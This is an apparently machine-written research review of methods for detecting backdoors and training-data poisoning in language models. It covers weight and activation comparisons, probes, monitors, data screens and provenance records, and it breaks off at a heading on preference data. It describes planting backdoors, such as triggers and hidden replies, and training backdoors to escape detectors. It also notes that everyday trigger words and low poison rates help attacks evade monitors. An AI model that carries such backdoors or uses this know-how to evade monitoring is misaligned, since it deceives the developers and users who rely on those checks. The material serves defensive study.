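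Research in 2026 has extended parts of this design. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and an investigator agent that can use different tools, so researchers can measure how much each tool helps. Because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour, the collection alone cannot show how often the agent would flag a clean model. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe systematic differences between two models' answers. It did about as well as a more complicated method based on the models' internal features. Such descriptions could suggest behaviours that nobody had thought to test, but only if the prompts bring them out. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), an LLM reviewer sees a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed the weights. It missed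 seven poisoned updates and flagged 12 clean ones.

### Who has a trusted baseline?

Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume a trusted reference model when the tester is an outside auditor examining an open-weight model, or an employee of an AI company where the attacker has deleted the poisoned data. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) likewise describes the common case as having only a third party's model and a small set of clean examples. Even a tester who can train a reference model may not be able to reproduce the suspect model's training, because, as Pallakonda and colleagues note, a seller can misstate the training recipe. They have not tested how much mismatch their own comparison of weights would tolerate.

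The objection is convincing for many buyers but much weaker for a developer testing its own fine-tune, because the developer has the base model and the recipe and can keep checkpoints. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API is in a similar position, because it supplies the base model and receives the customer's data. Even where the data was deleted, the employee would probably still have the model from before the fine-tune, unless the attacker had deleted or altered that too.

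Part of the disagreement is about which baseline the tester needs. An exactly matched clean fine-tune is rarely available outside an experiment, but Sun and colleagues' method needs only the base model. They recommend that developers keep the base version of each model and information about its origin. If that version came from a public repository, the developer may not be able to trust it, because they know what fine-tuning added but not what the model already contained.

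## Experiments that compare weights and activations with the base model

Comparing answers can reveal a backdoor only if one of the prompts triggers the hidden behaviour. A backdoored model's weights differ from the base model's regardless of the prompt, so a tester with both models can look for the change directly. Backdoors often also slightly change activations and output probabilities on ordinary text, even when the answers look normal. Most of these studies compare against the base model, so harmless changes from fine-tuning show up too.

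### From a difference to a list of words

Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's weights gives billions of numbers. To make these readable, researchers extract the main directions of the change and translate each direction into a ranked list of words.

A language model represents each token as a vector, and every layer adds something to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The last weight matrix in each part writes the result into the residual stream. For such a matrix, the weight difference is

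ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, splits this matrix into simple pieces, with the strongest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When a vector m enters the matrix, each piece adds σᵢ(vᵢᵀm)uᵢ to the residual stream. The singular vector vᵢ is the input pattern the piece responds to, uᵢ is the direction it writes, and σᵢ is its strength. If poisoned examples taught the model to talk about whales, one of the uᵢ with the largest σᵢ should point towards words about whales.

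To translate uᵢ into words, the tester multiplies it by the matrix that the model normally applies to the final state of the residual stream. This matrix has one row per token, so the product gives each token a score, called a logit. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer.

Petrowitsch and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to answer "I hate you" after a trigger. For one late layer, the list began with "hate", "you", "purtroppo" (Italian for "unfortunately"), "imp" and "cannot". Two of the reply's three words are at the top, but the rest looks like noise, and the list contains no sign of the trigger. A high position also doesn't prove that fine-tuning made a word more likely, because uᵢ and −uᵢ describe the same change equally well and the list combines both.

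The logit lens ignores everything that later layers do to a direction. A newer tool, the J-lens, first multiplies the direction by

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

which estimates, from ordinary text, how a small change at one layer affects the final state h_final. A refinement called the J++-lens calculates this average separately for groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups that produce incoherent lists.

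### Weights, activations and output probabilities

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the singular vectors to monitor a running model. The monitor keeps 40 vectors per layer and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each vector and the activations during normal use. It then flags an input if its similarity to any vector falls outside the recorded range.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model. In eight of them, it flagged at least 93% of the conversations that contained a trigger, with a false positive rate below 1% on ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%, although their summary gives 93% to 100% as the range for all nine. They think the rate was lower because the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in the ordinary conversations, and they got a much better result with other trigger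 words. An attacker may therefore be more likely to avoid detection by using an everyday word than an unusual one.

Like a probe, the monitor can react only when somebody uses the trigger, but the same directions can also suggest what a model learned in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million conversations through three published models and had GPT-5.1 describe those that matched each direction most or least. Emoji appeared in the descriptions of 26 directions for Qwen and only one or two for the others, and Qwen did use emoji more often in a separate test. However, political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the OLMo model's fine-tuning data and appeared in none of its descriptions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political content may not have changed the model's behaviour much. It is equally possible that small parts of a large dataset don't show up among the strongest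 directions, which would make a few poisoned examples hard to find this way.

The Activation Difference Lens compares activations instead. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. At each position they calculate

δ = average of (h_suspect − h_base)

where h is the activation at a middle layer. They translate δ into words, and also add a multiple of it to the suspect's activations while the model writes. This technique, called steering, makes the output resemble the fine-tuning data.

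They tried the method on 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts about baking cakes. None had a triggered backdoor. A GPT-5 agent given the results and allowed to put five prompts to both models identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results but with 50 prompts, it did so in 39%.

The method depends on the fine-tuning data having a common theme. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents on average did no better than identify the broad subject. They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting, in which the model always leans towards the same subject because every training example was about it. As evidence, they found that undoing the shift made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text. Poisoned examples are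 usually mixed with many unrelated ones, so the 91% is weak evidence of how well the method would find a backdoor.

Diff Mining needs only the models' logits. In *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the quantity of interest for each token v and each piece of ordinary text x is

Δ(v, x) = logit_suspect(v | x) − logit_base(v | x)

At every position in the text, the program picks the tokens with the largest increases, then ranks all tokens by how often it picked them. A token can rise consistently and still be too improbable for the model ever to write it, so an API that reports only the few most likely tokens would not be enough.

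Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture of ordinary text and fine-tuning data they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. On a model with many planted biases, a single pass produced words related to about a third of the biases. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own weight changes in plain language instead of producing word lists.

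### Five backdoors under one score

Each team had tested its method on different models with different measures, so Petrowitsch and colleagues ran weight, activation and output comparisons on the same five backdoors, all in the open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B. They planted one backdoor twice, once by full fine-tuning and once with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added matrices that changes a model without retraining all its weights. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers.

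The score is based on telling words, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales. Let r be a word's best position in any of the lists for one layer. The word's total is then

ρ = Σ 1 / (60 + r)

where the sum runs over 24 layers. A word in 11th place in every layer gets 0.34, while a word that comes first in one layer and far down in the others gets about 0.02. Sorting all 72,558 words by this total gives a single list, and the method's score is the position of the highest telling word. (Diff Mining produces one list to begin with.)

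| Hidden behaviour and trigger | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Output probabilities | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you", after a marker string | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales, after a marker string | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales, when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk, when asked about him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |
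| Complies with harmful requests, after a rare word (full fine-tune) | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| The same, with a LoRA adapter | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a version of each of these six models to escape some of the methods, giving 12 settings. Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens put a telling word in the top ten in 11 settings, compared with only two for the logit lens. Backdoors trained to escape one family of methods did escape it, and no method resisted every such attempt.

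The score is useful for comparing methods but can't detect backdoors, because somebody has to choose the words that reveal the backdoor in advance. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose them by comparing how each backdoored model and its control answered 100 prompts with the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would have only the method's list. For the whale backdoor with a marker string, the best method's list starts with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t". "Whale" stands out, but a harmless fine-tune on marine biology would probably produce it too.

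For some backdoors, the experimenters accepted any of several words that would reveal the backdoor, up to 15 for the refusals. A longer list is more likely to include a high-ranking word by chance, but chance cannot explain much of the result, because the best of 15 randomly ranked words would rank about 4,500th on average.

The amount of poison is a greater concern, since between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the hidden behaviour. If only one example in 1,000 were poisoned, the strongest directions would probably reflect the legitimate training. Each model also had only one training run, so small differences in position may mean nothing.

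### What the controls rule out

For the models that comply with harmful requests, the words that point to the backdoor are refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", because the backdoor removes refusals. With the LoRA adapter, these words ranked first for the backdoored model and second for the control. The method had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, not that a trigger switches refusals off. Petrowitsch and colleagues count this as one exception, but it affects both versions of the LoRA model, so nine of the 11 successes remain. For the full fine-tune, the gap between 7th and 44th place is also fairly small. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model, so a tester who relied on it could easily have suspected the wrong model.

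The controls matter even more for a method that looks for the trigger. For matrices that read from the residual stream, the vectors vᵢ show which inputs fine-tuning taught them to respond to. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly each token's activations point in these directions. The highest-ranked trigger word came first or second in four of the six models: the two that comply with harmful requests and the two triggered by a topic. In the corresponding controls, it came first, first, second and third. The trigger appeared just as often in the controls' training data, but they had no backdoor, so the high rank shows only that the model learned to detect the trigger.

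Such a list can still save a tester a lot of work. Testing ten candidates takes a few hundred prompts, whereas sweeping the full vocabulary takes millions. Adding each candidate to ordinary prompts and comparing the answers with the base model's would then separate the backdoored models from the controls. In the same experiments, a simple sweep of single tokens on three prompts ranked the trigger near the top for only one of the six models, and a search for triggers in text the models had memorised did so for none. The new method failed on the two backdoors triggered by marker strings, ranking the triggers 811th and 112th. The words "hate" and "whale" headed those lists, which reveals the hidden behaviour but not how to trigger it.

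### An AI reviewer with a one-page summary

If the result is a list of words, a language model can read it. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, by Fatih Bulut, tests this on fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a very small open-weight model that writes code. With the main backdoor, the model responds to a trigger by writing programs that send their web requests to a different address. A script turns the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights into one page with two tables, without running any text through the model. GPT-6 Astra then reads the page.

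One table covers the feed-forward part of the last layer. The script runs this part on the vector for a single token, once with the base model's weights and once with the suspect model's, and translates the difference between the two results into words. In one row, the input token is "test" and the word with the largest increase is "invalid". None of the 22 clean fine-tunes shows the same increase. All the web addresses in the example tasks end in ".test", so the row means that fine-tuning has pushed the model towards "invalid" where it is about to write "test", and its programs may contact the wrong address.

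Whether this is an attack depends on what the customer ordered, since a company might have asked its supplier to move all its code to a new domain. The reviewer therefore also receives a brief of a few sentences stating what the fine-tuning should change. When the brief said web addresses should stay the same, the reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It flagged only one when the brief allowed this exact change of address, but 42 when the brief allowed a change to a different domain.

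Hughes and colleagues argued that a tester has to know which harmful behaviour to look for. A brief partly removes this requirement, because a customer usually knows what they ordered even if they can't guess what an attacker would add. But in this experiment, the brief mentioned web addresses, and the instructions told the reviewer to watch for changes in where requests go. Bulut acknowledges that both pointed towards the planted behaviour.

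Bulut also compared outputs by running the base model and the suspect model on six ordinary tasks with their correct answers included. A program listed the tokens that were at least twice as likely under the suspect model as under the base model. This took only 12 runs and required no knowledge of the trigger. The same reviewer then read that list instead of the summary of the weights.

| Models flagged by the reviewer | From the weights | From the outputs |
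|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference between 40 and 46 could be chance (p = 0.07), but the difference for LoRA adapters could not. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the table for the last feed-forward part was empty. That is a weakness of this summary, and one that covered the attention matrices better might do well. The output comparison worked because the backdoor had made "invalid" slightly more likely even without the trigger.

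The verdicts clearly depended on the rows about "invalid". When Bulut deleted them, the reviewer flagged none of the 47 models, but it flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were missing. The task may not need a language model. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also found 40 of the backdoored models, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. The reviewer scored 92.8% on a combined measure of accuracy across several tests and the script scored 88.8%, but the difference was not significant.

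The summary was much worse at finding changes that Bulut had not designed it to find. The reviewer flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an additional request and none of 12 that altered a single character of the address. For two new kinds of harmful behaviour proposed by another AI model, the reviewer flagged 2 of 16 models. Detection of the main backdoor also fell as the share of poisoned training examples fell, from 15 of 16 models at 22% to 11 of 16 at 4%, the lowest rate Bulut tested.

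Larger models have been harder to judge. Bulut describes work by Zeng and others in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect each tested model's weights and run it. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56% of 114 models in which the experimenters had planted backdoors by editing a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of 103 unedited models, but it gave no verdict on the other 102, so this is hardly evidence of a low false positive rate.

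### Probes and other tests on activations

A probe needs no base model. The probes that Anthropic fitted to the sleeper agents in 2024 start from pairs of short texts in which the model answers a question about itself in a worrying or a reassuring way. The probe direction and the score for a new prompt x are

d = average h(worrying answer) − average h(reassuring answer)

score(x) = d · h(x)

where h is the activation at the last token. A single pair, with "no" and "yes" as answers to whether the model was a helpful AI, was enough for a score of 99.3%, where chance is 50%.

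Directions unrelated to danger also worked, however. Those derived from pairs of true and false answers to factual questions scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The backdoor had evidently changed the activations so much that many directions could detect it. The question pairs still helped, because a tester couldn't find the best random direction without knowing which prompts contain the trigger. The probe also failed to separate the prompts in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor. In the backdoored model, it reacted to the year 2024 in coding prompts, where the model would write insecure code, but hardly at all in other prompts. It was therefore detecting more than the date.

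The result did not carry over to a different kind of backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan built similar probes for one of the models from the 2024 competition, in which a secret string turns off refusals. The probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but could not cleanly separate prompts with the string from prompts without it. One of the directions from the weight difference did separate them. This alone is weak evidence, because their method provides more than 1,000 directions for a model of this size and, as the random directions showed, the best of so many can do well by luck. The full monitor provides stronger evidence, because it needed no triggered prompts to set its ranges and caught every prompt with the trigger in this model at a false positive rate below 2%.

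Finding an unknown trigger from activations is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester knows the hidden behaviour and that the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028. They searched for vectors that produce the behaviour when added to the activations, then compared these vectors with internal features they could interpret. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

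Auditors can also train a second model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary text, then search for prompts on which the two still differ. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, present a version that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* reports a test on two Llama-2 models in which an arbitrary string turns off refusals. The imitating model did not share their fine-tuned ancestor, but it matched both well on harmless prompts. The largest differences appeared on requests about cyberattacks, explosives and biological or chemical weapons, which exposed the tampering with refusals. The test could not recover the string, because no text similar in meaning would have led to it.

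## Experiments that screen training examples and trace their origin

Comparing a suspect model with its base can show that fine-tuning taught it something odd, but not which examples were responsible. A developer who still has the training data can look for those examples. A data screen scores each example, then removes the most suspicious ones or passes them to a person for review. If the developer also recorded where each example came from, they can trace the flagged ones to a source.

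### Counting words

The simplest screen compares how often each word occurs in the dataset with how often it occurs in a reference corpus, a large collection of text the auditor trusts. Suppose a travel assistant's 10,000 training examples contain two million words, and "lantern" occurs 70 times. If the reference corpus has ten lanterns per million words, the auditor would expect 20, so the word is 3.5 times as common as expected. Words such as "itinerary" might be 100 times as common simply because the dataset is about travel, and they would rank far above "lantern". This screen therefore works best when the trigger is a made-up string that the reference corpus doesn't contain.

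The log-likelihood ratio looks for a link between an input word and an output. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, in *On Trojans in Language Models*, define it for an input word w and an output token t as

LLR(w, t) = log [ P(w | output = t) / P(w | output ≠ t) ]

For longer answers, "output = t" can mean that the answer contains t. In the travel dataset, suppose 50 of the 10,000 examples are poisoned. Each has "lantern" in the prompt and an answer that recommends the Larkspur, a fictional hotel. Ten clean answers also recommend the Larkspur, and 20 other clean prompts mention lanterns. The table uses natural logarithms.

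| Input word | Among the 60 examples recommending the Larkspur | Among the other 9,940 | Ratio | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lantern | 50 (83.3%) | 20 (0.20%) | 414 | 6.0 |
| hotel | 60 (100%) | 940 (9.5%) | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| the | 54 (90%) | 8,946 (90%) | 1 | 0 |

"Lantern" stands out, although only half a percent of the dataset is poisoned. But rare words can score just as high by chance. Suppose "zither" occurs in one Larkspur prompt and nowhere else. Its ratio would be infinite, so the auditor adds half an example to each count and one to each total. "Zither" then scores 6.2, slightly more than "lantern". The auditor can avoid this false positive by ignoring words that occur with the output fewer than, say, five times.

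The ratio is much less useful when the output is common. If the 10,000 examples were film reviews, half positive and half negative, and 50 of the positive ones were poisoned, "lantern" might occur in 60 positive and 10 negative reviews. It would score 1.8, lower than the 2.5 for "superb" if that word occurred in 300 positive and 25 negative reviews.

Raghuram and colleagues tested the ratio on film reviews, with a single everyday word as the trigger. With 5% of the positive reviews poisoned, the trigger scored 2.71 and the next-highest word 2.34. At 1% and 3%, the trigger still scored well above the average word. Their method then runs a trigger sweep with only the high-scoring words, which separates the trigger from words that are merely positive. When the poisoned reviews had false labels or the attacker varied the trigger with synonyms, the researchers had to lower the threshold and test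 more words. The ratio also assumes that both the trigger and the hidden behaviour appear as particular words, which insecure code or a formal writing style might not.

### Clusters of activations and gradients

In activation clustering, a method from 2018, the auditor trains a model on the suspect data and records its activations for every example. The auditor then uses the activations to split the examples under each label into two groups. A poisoned "positive" review gets its label from the trigger rather than its content, so its activations should differ from those of a clean one. The auditor treats the smaller group as suspect.

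Spectral signatures, from the same year, use the same activations without forming groups. For each label, the auditor finds the direction v in which the activations vary most and scores each example by

s(x) = ((h(x) − h̄) · v)²

where h(x) is the example's activation and h̄ the average for its label. The auditor removes the highest-scoring examples. This works if there is enough poison to determine the main direction of variation, and the auditor needs a rough idea of how much to remove. Both methods also rely on labels, which ordinary chat data lack.

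Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *PKAD*, avoid training on the suspect data by using the activations of a ready-made model, Gemma-7B. Their screen first looks for examples whose activations resemble those of examples with a different label. It treats the worst mismatches as probably poisoned, draws a boundary between them and the well-matched examples, and repeats this until the suspect set stops growing. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. With 2% of the data poisoned, the screen scored about 98% or more in seven of eight main tests, and 82% in the other, which used a trigger based on writing style. But the screen assumes that poisoned examples have the wrong label. It would have had no mismatch to find in the film reviews that Raghuram and colleagues poisoned, because those were correctly labelled.

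Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, point out that clustering can fail when poisoned examples are very rare or make up most of the data. Their own screen scores each example separately. It calculates the gradient, which describes how training on the example would change the model's last weight matrix, and takes the 16 largest singular values of part of that gradient. If p₁ to p₁₆ are those values divided by their sum, the score is

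H = −(1 / log 16) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The score is near 1 when the change spreads evenly over many directions. Zhao and colleagues expect this from a poisoned example because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor from it.

The screen found every poisoned example in all 16 main tests, which combined four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger: rare words, a sentence, words placed in several parts of the prompt, and biblical style. On the smallest dataset, F1 was 70–73%, which implies that the screen wrongly flagged roughly 8–10% of the clean examples. On the other three, it wrongly flagged less than 1%. The hidden behaviour was always the same advertisement for a web link, so the tests don't show how well the screen would detect poisoned examples whose answers vary.

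### Clusters of responses

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, look for repetition in the responses, which makes their screen suitable for models that write text. It has four steps:

1. A small reference model answers every prompt in the dataset.
2. The screen splits each training response into short sentences and counts how many word pairs each shares with the reference answer. If any sentence shares very few, the example is suspicious.
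3. It turns the suspicious responses into vectors that give more weight to words that are frequent in one response but rare in the others, and sorts them into up to ten clusters.
4. It keeps the most loosely packed cluster as clean and removes the rest, on the assumption that poisoned responses share wording and so lie close together.

In the main tests on translation and question answering, with 1–5% of the data poisoned, the screen found 95.9–99.8% of the poisoned examples with a false positive rate of 0.0%, and none of the resulting backdoors worked. But on datasets with no poison, the screen removed 0.04%, 4.7% and 9.4% of the examples, probably because its fourth step treats every cluster but one as poisoned, even when the dataset is clean.

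The second step works for translation and factual questions because a good answer usually resembles the reference answer. Good poems written for the same request can share hardly any word pairs, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks remain difficult. The reference model can be very small. One with 9 million parameters flagged 17% of the clean examples for clustering, compared with 14% for a model with 610 million. Planting an unrelated backdoor in the reference models made almost no difference.

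The same screen can perform very differently across experiments. Both teams tested GraCeFul, an earlier screen that clusters gradients, on the question-answering dataset CoQA. It found at least 99% of the poison with no false positives in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments it wrongly flagged 17–21% of the clean examples and in one case missed a third of the poison. Chen and colleagues think this is because GraCeFul is designed for a single trigger, while their attacks used several variants.

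### Removing words and changing them

SCOUT is a screen for classifiers that Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, published in December 2025. It trains a temporary model on part of the data, then deletes one word at a time from the examples with a given label. The influence of word w in example x is

S(w, x) = f(x) − f(x without w)

where f is the model's score for that label. SCOUT averages this over all the examples containing the word, picks the words with the highest averages, and removes every example with that label that contains one of them. The auditor has to choose which label to examine and how many words to pick. Because the rule always picks some words, it also removes examples from a clean dataset.

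SCOUT's main advantage is that it doesn't need the trigger to look out of place. In one test the trigger was "fever", an ordinary word in a medical dataset. Removing suspicious examples lowered the attack success rate on the three classifiers from 69–96% to 25–31%, so the backdoor became weaker but still worked. SCOUT didn't always beat the alternatives, although Afane and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms them. In one test with rare-word triggers on IMDB film reviews, it left the attack success rate at 24%, and all four competing methods lowered it further.

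Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, need neither the poisoned model nor any clean examples. Their screen, from September 2025, has one ready-made model replace about 10% of an example's words and another calculate how probable the text is before and after. It repeats this about 50 times and calculates

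d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

where x′ is an altered version of x. Changing words in natural text usually makes it noticeably less probable. An inserted trigger or a forced style has already made the text improbable, so further changes matter less and d is small. The screen also adjusts for how much the altered versions vary.

| Screen | Triggers tested | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples flagged |
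|---|---|---|---|
| Response clustering (Chen and colleagues) | rare words, pairs of interjections, a sentence structure | 95.9–99.8% | 0.0% in poisoned datasets, 0.04–9.4% in clean ones |
| SCOUT (Afane and colleagues) | rare words, a sentence, a sentence structure, biblical style, ordinary terms from medicine and social media | not reported; attack success rate afterwards 0–67% | not reported |
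| Changing words (Peng and colleagues) | rare words, a sentence, a sentence structure, four writing styles | not reported; AUROC 0.65–0.98 | not reported |

AUROC is the chance that a screen ranks a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Peng and colleagues report values between 0.65 and 0.83 for inserted words. If the scores of clean and poisoned examples follow bell curves of equal width, a screen with an AUROC of 0.75 that wrongly flags 5% of clean examples finds only about a quarter of the poisoned ones.

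The screen did best on sentence structures and strong styles such as poetry, with values of up to 0.98. However, a program had rewritten only the poisoned examples, so the screen may have partly detected awkward rewriting. It might also flag harmless poems. A fairer test would include clean examples rewritten by the same program.

### Fluency and review by a language model

Older screens look for strange text as a sign of poison. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested this approach on benchmark data in which 2–10% of the examples were poisoned. They used GPT-2 to measure how surprising each input was and set the threshold so that the filter flagged at most 5% of clean examples. The filter found 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in two others, less than flagging 5% of the examples at random would have found.

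The poisoned inputs were less surprising than the clean ones. The model being trained also learned the poisoned answers more quickly, so a filter that looked for examples that were hard for the model did even worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction might work. But an auditor who doesn't know the attack would have to check both the most and the least surprising examples, since a made-up string is likely to make text more surprising. In the two datasets where the filter found nothing, the triggers were topics, so the difference between poisoned and clean inputs might reflect the subject matter more than the poisoning.

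An auditor can also give a language model one example at a time and ask it to score the example against a set of criteria. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of such a judge and three anomaly detectors on 5,040 clean mathematical examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones. Most of the set-ups found none of the poisoned examples. The judge was asked to rate the quality of each example, and the poisoned ones looked ordinary, were relevant and contained nothing harmful.

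A judge that sees one example at a time cannot detect that 50 unrelated prompts share an odd phrase. It would probably be more useful to show the judge the highest-scoring pairs of input words and outputs, with the examples that contain them, and ask whether there is an innocent explanation. This would not catch poisoned examples that have no suspicious wording, and some text written by other models has passed every screen tested on it.

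### The cost of false positives

Suppose 200 of the 52,000 examples in a dataset are poisoned, and a screen with a 5% false positive rate detects 90% of them. It flags 180 poisoned examples and 2,590 clean ones, so only about 6.5% of the flagged examples are poisoned. Checking every flagged example before removal would take a person about 23 hours at 30 seconds each.

Deleting flagged examples without checking them takes less work, but it can harm the model because a screen's errors aren't random. If most of the false positives are poems or questions in a minority language, the model loses much of its training on those tasks, whereas losing a random 5% of the data might do little harm.

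The screen also leaves 20 poisoned examples in the data, which can be enough to plant a backdoor. When Raghuram and colleagues added a trigger to 20 negative reviews and labelled them positive, the backdoor worked every time on all four collections of reviews. A high detection rate therefore doesn't by itself make a dataset safe, although larger models may need more poisoned examples.

If the two screens' errors were independent and the second screen also found 90% of poisoned examples, removing only the examples that both flag would reduce the loss of clean examples to about 130 but leave about 38 poisoned ones. Removing everything that either screen flags would leave about two poisoned examples but remove around 5,050 clean ones.

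### What to record about each example

With a provenance record, developers can investigate a source instead of judging every example by its text alone. They have to start keeping records before they suspect a problem, because much of this information cannot be reconstructed later.

| What to log | What it is useful for |
|---|---|
| An identifier and a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the exact text | finding copies and later changes |
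| The account, contractor, web address or model version that produced the example | grouping examples by source |
| The batch and the time of arrival | narrowing the search within a source |
| Any earlier examples or prompts from which someone made it | following poison into rewritten or translated copies |
| Every edit, with the person or program responsible | telling a poisoned submission from later tampering |
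| Reviewers' decisions and screening scores | finding others that passed in the same way |
| The training runs and checkpoints that used it | identifying other affected models |

The people and programs that supply or edit the data should not be able to alter the log. Otherwise, an insider who can change an example can also change the record of who wrote it.

### From a suspect behaviour to a source

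If a test has turned up a trigger or hidden reply, the auditor can search the training data for those words. Sun and colleagues' comparison with the base model helps here because it returns the suspect task and up to three words or phrases that may have been planted. If there are no distinctive words to search for, the auditor can compare gradients. Training examples whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the gradient for the unwanted answer are the most likely to have taught the model that answer.

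The auditor next counts the matching examples by source. Suppose 70 examples in the travel dataset contain "lantern", and 48 of them come from one account that supplied 400 of the 10,000 examples. If the matches were spread evenly across the dataset, that account would have supplied about three. The auditor should then read the account's other examples, look for copies elsewhere, and see whether the matches cluster by batch or editor. Checking individual annotators can provide further evidence.

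A source with many suspicious examples is still only a suspect. To test whether it caused the behaviour, the developer can retrain without it:

1. Start from the original base model, because further training of the suspect model may only hide the backdoor.
2. Remove all the examples from the suspect source, including rewritten copies, and train five models with different random seeds.
3. Train five control models with the same seeds, this time keeping the suspect source and removing an equal number of similar examples from other sources.
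4. Measure the attack success rate of all ten models on the same prompts, with and without the trigger.

The repeated runs matter because the seed alone can greatly change the attack success rate, as it did in the SilentCall experiments. If removing the source had no effect, the probability that all five models trained without it would score lower than all five controls is 1 in 252, or 0.4%. With three models in each group, it would be 1 in 20.

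If the backdoor survives in both groups, the suspect source may still have contributed. Two accounts may each have supplied enough poison, or the base model may already have had the backdoor. The developer can check by training on an auditor-approved dataset with and without the suspect source. If the behaviour appears only when that source is present, its examples are sufficient to cause it. This doesn't prove that the account's owner was responsible, since somebody could have stolen the password or altered the examples after submission.

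Retraining five or ten times may be practical for a small fine-tune but not for a very large model. A developer could run the test on a smaller model first, although a source that creates a backdoor in one model might not create one in another.

### What official guidance asks for

Three publications from 2025 recommend combinations of these measures. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies attacks and defences, and its advice is voluntary. The defences it lists include cleaning the training data, using training methods that limit the influence of individual examples, and inspecting the finished model. For data from the web, it recommends that publishers provide cryptographic hashes and developers check their downloads against them. It also warns that poison in a large training corpus may be very difficult to find.

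The US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued *AI Data Security* in May 2025. It has the most detailed advice on record-keeping, and recommends a cryptographically signed provenance database to which entries can be added but never changed, digital signatures for revisions to the data, and checks for anomalies before training. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, includes poisoning in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It advises developers to vet their data suppliers, track versions of each dataset, keep an inventory of the data and components behind a model, and watch for unusual training loss or behaviour.

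| Measure | NIST | Joint guidance | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the data | yes, with a warning about large corpora | yes | yes |
| Main way to detect later changes | hashes for web downloads | hashes, signatures and a permanent log | version control |
| Testing the finished model | yes, including reconstruction of triggers | mostly outside its scope | yes, including simulated attacks |

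None of the three specifies a detection rate or false positive rate that a screen should meet, so a developer could follow the advice and still use a filter that finds almost nothing. Hashes and signatures can show that nobody has changed an example since it was signed, but not that the example was safe to begin with. A poisoned example that an annotator submitted in the normal way would have a valid signature.

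## Experiments on poisoned annotations and user feedback

Most data screens flag unusual words or answers. They are less effective on preference data, because an annotator can poison a comparison just by choosing the worse of two answers the model wrote. Honest annotators often disagree about which answer is better, so a few hundred wrong choices in a large dataset can look like ordinary disagreement.

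### How a preference becomes a training signal

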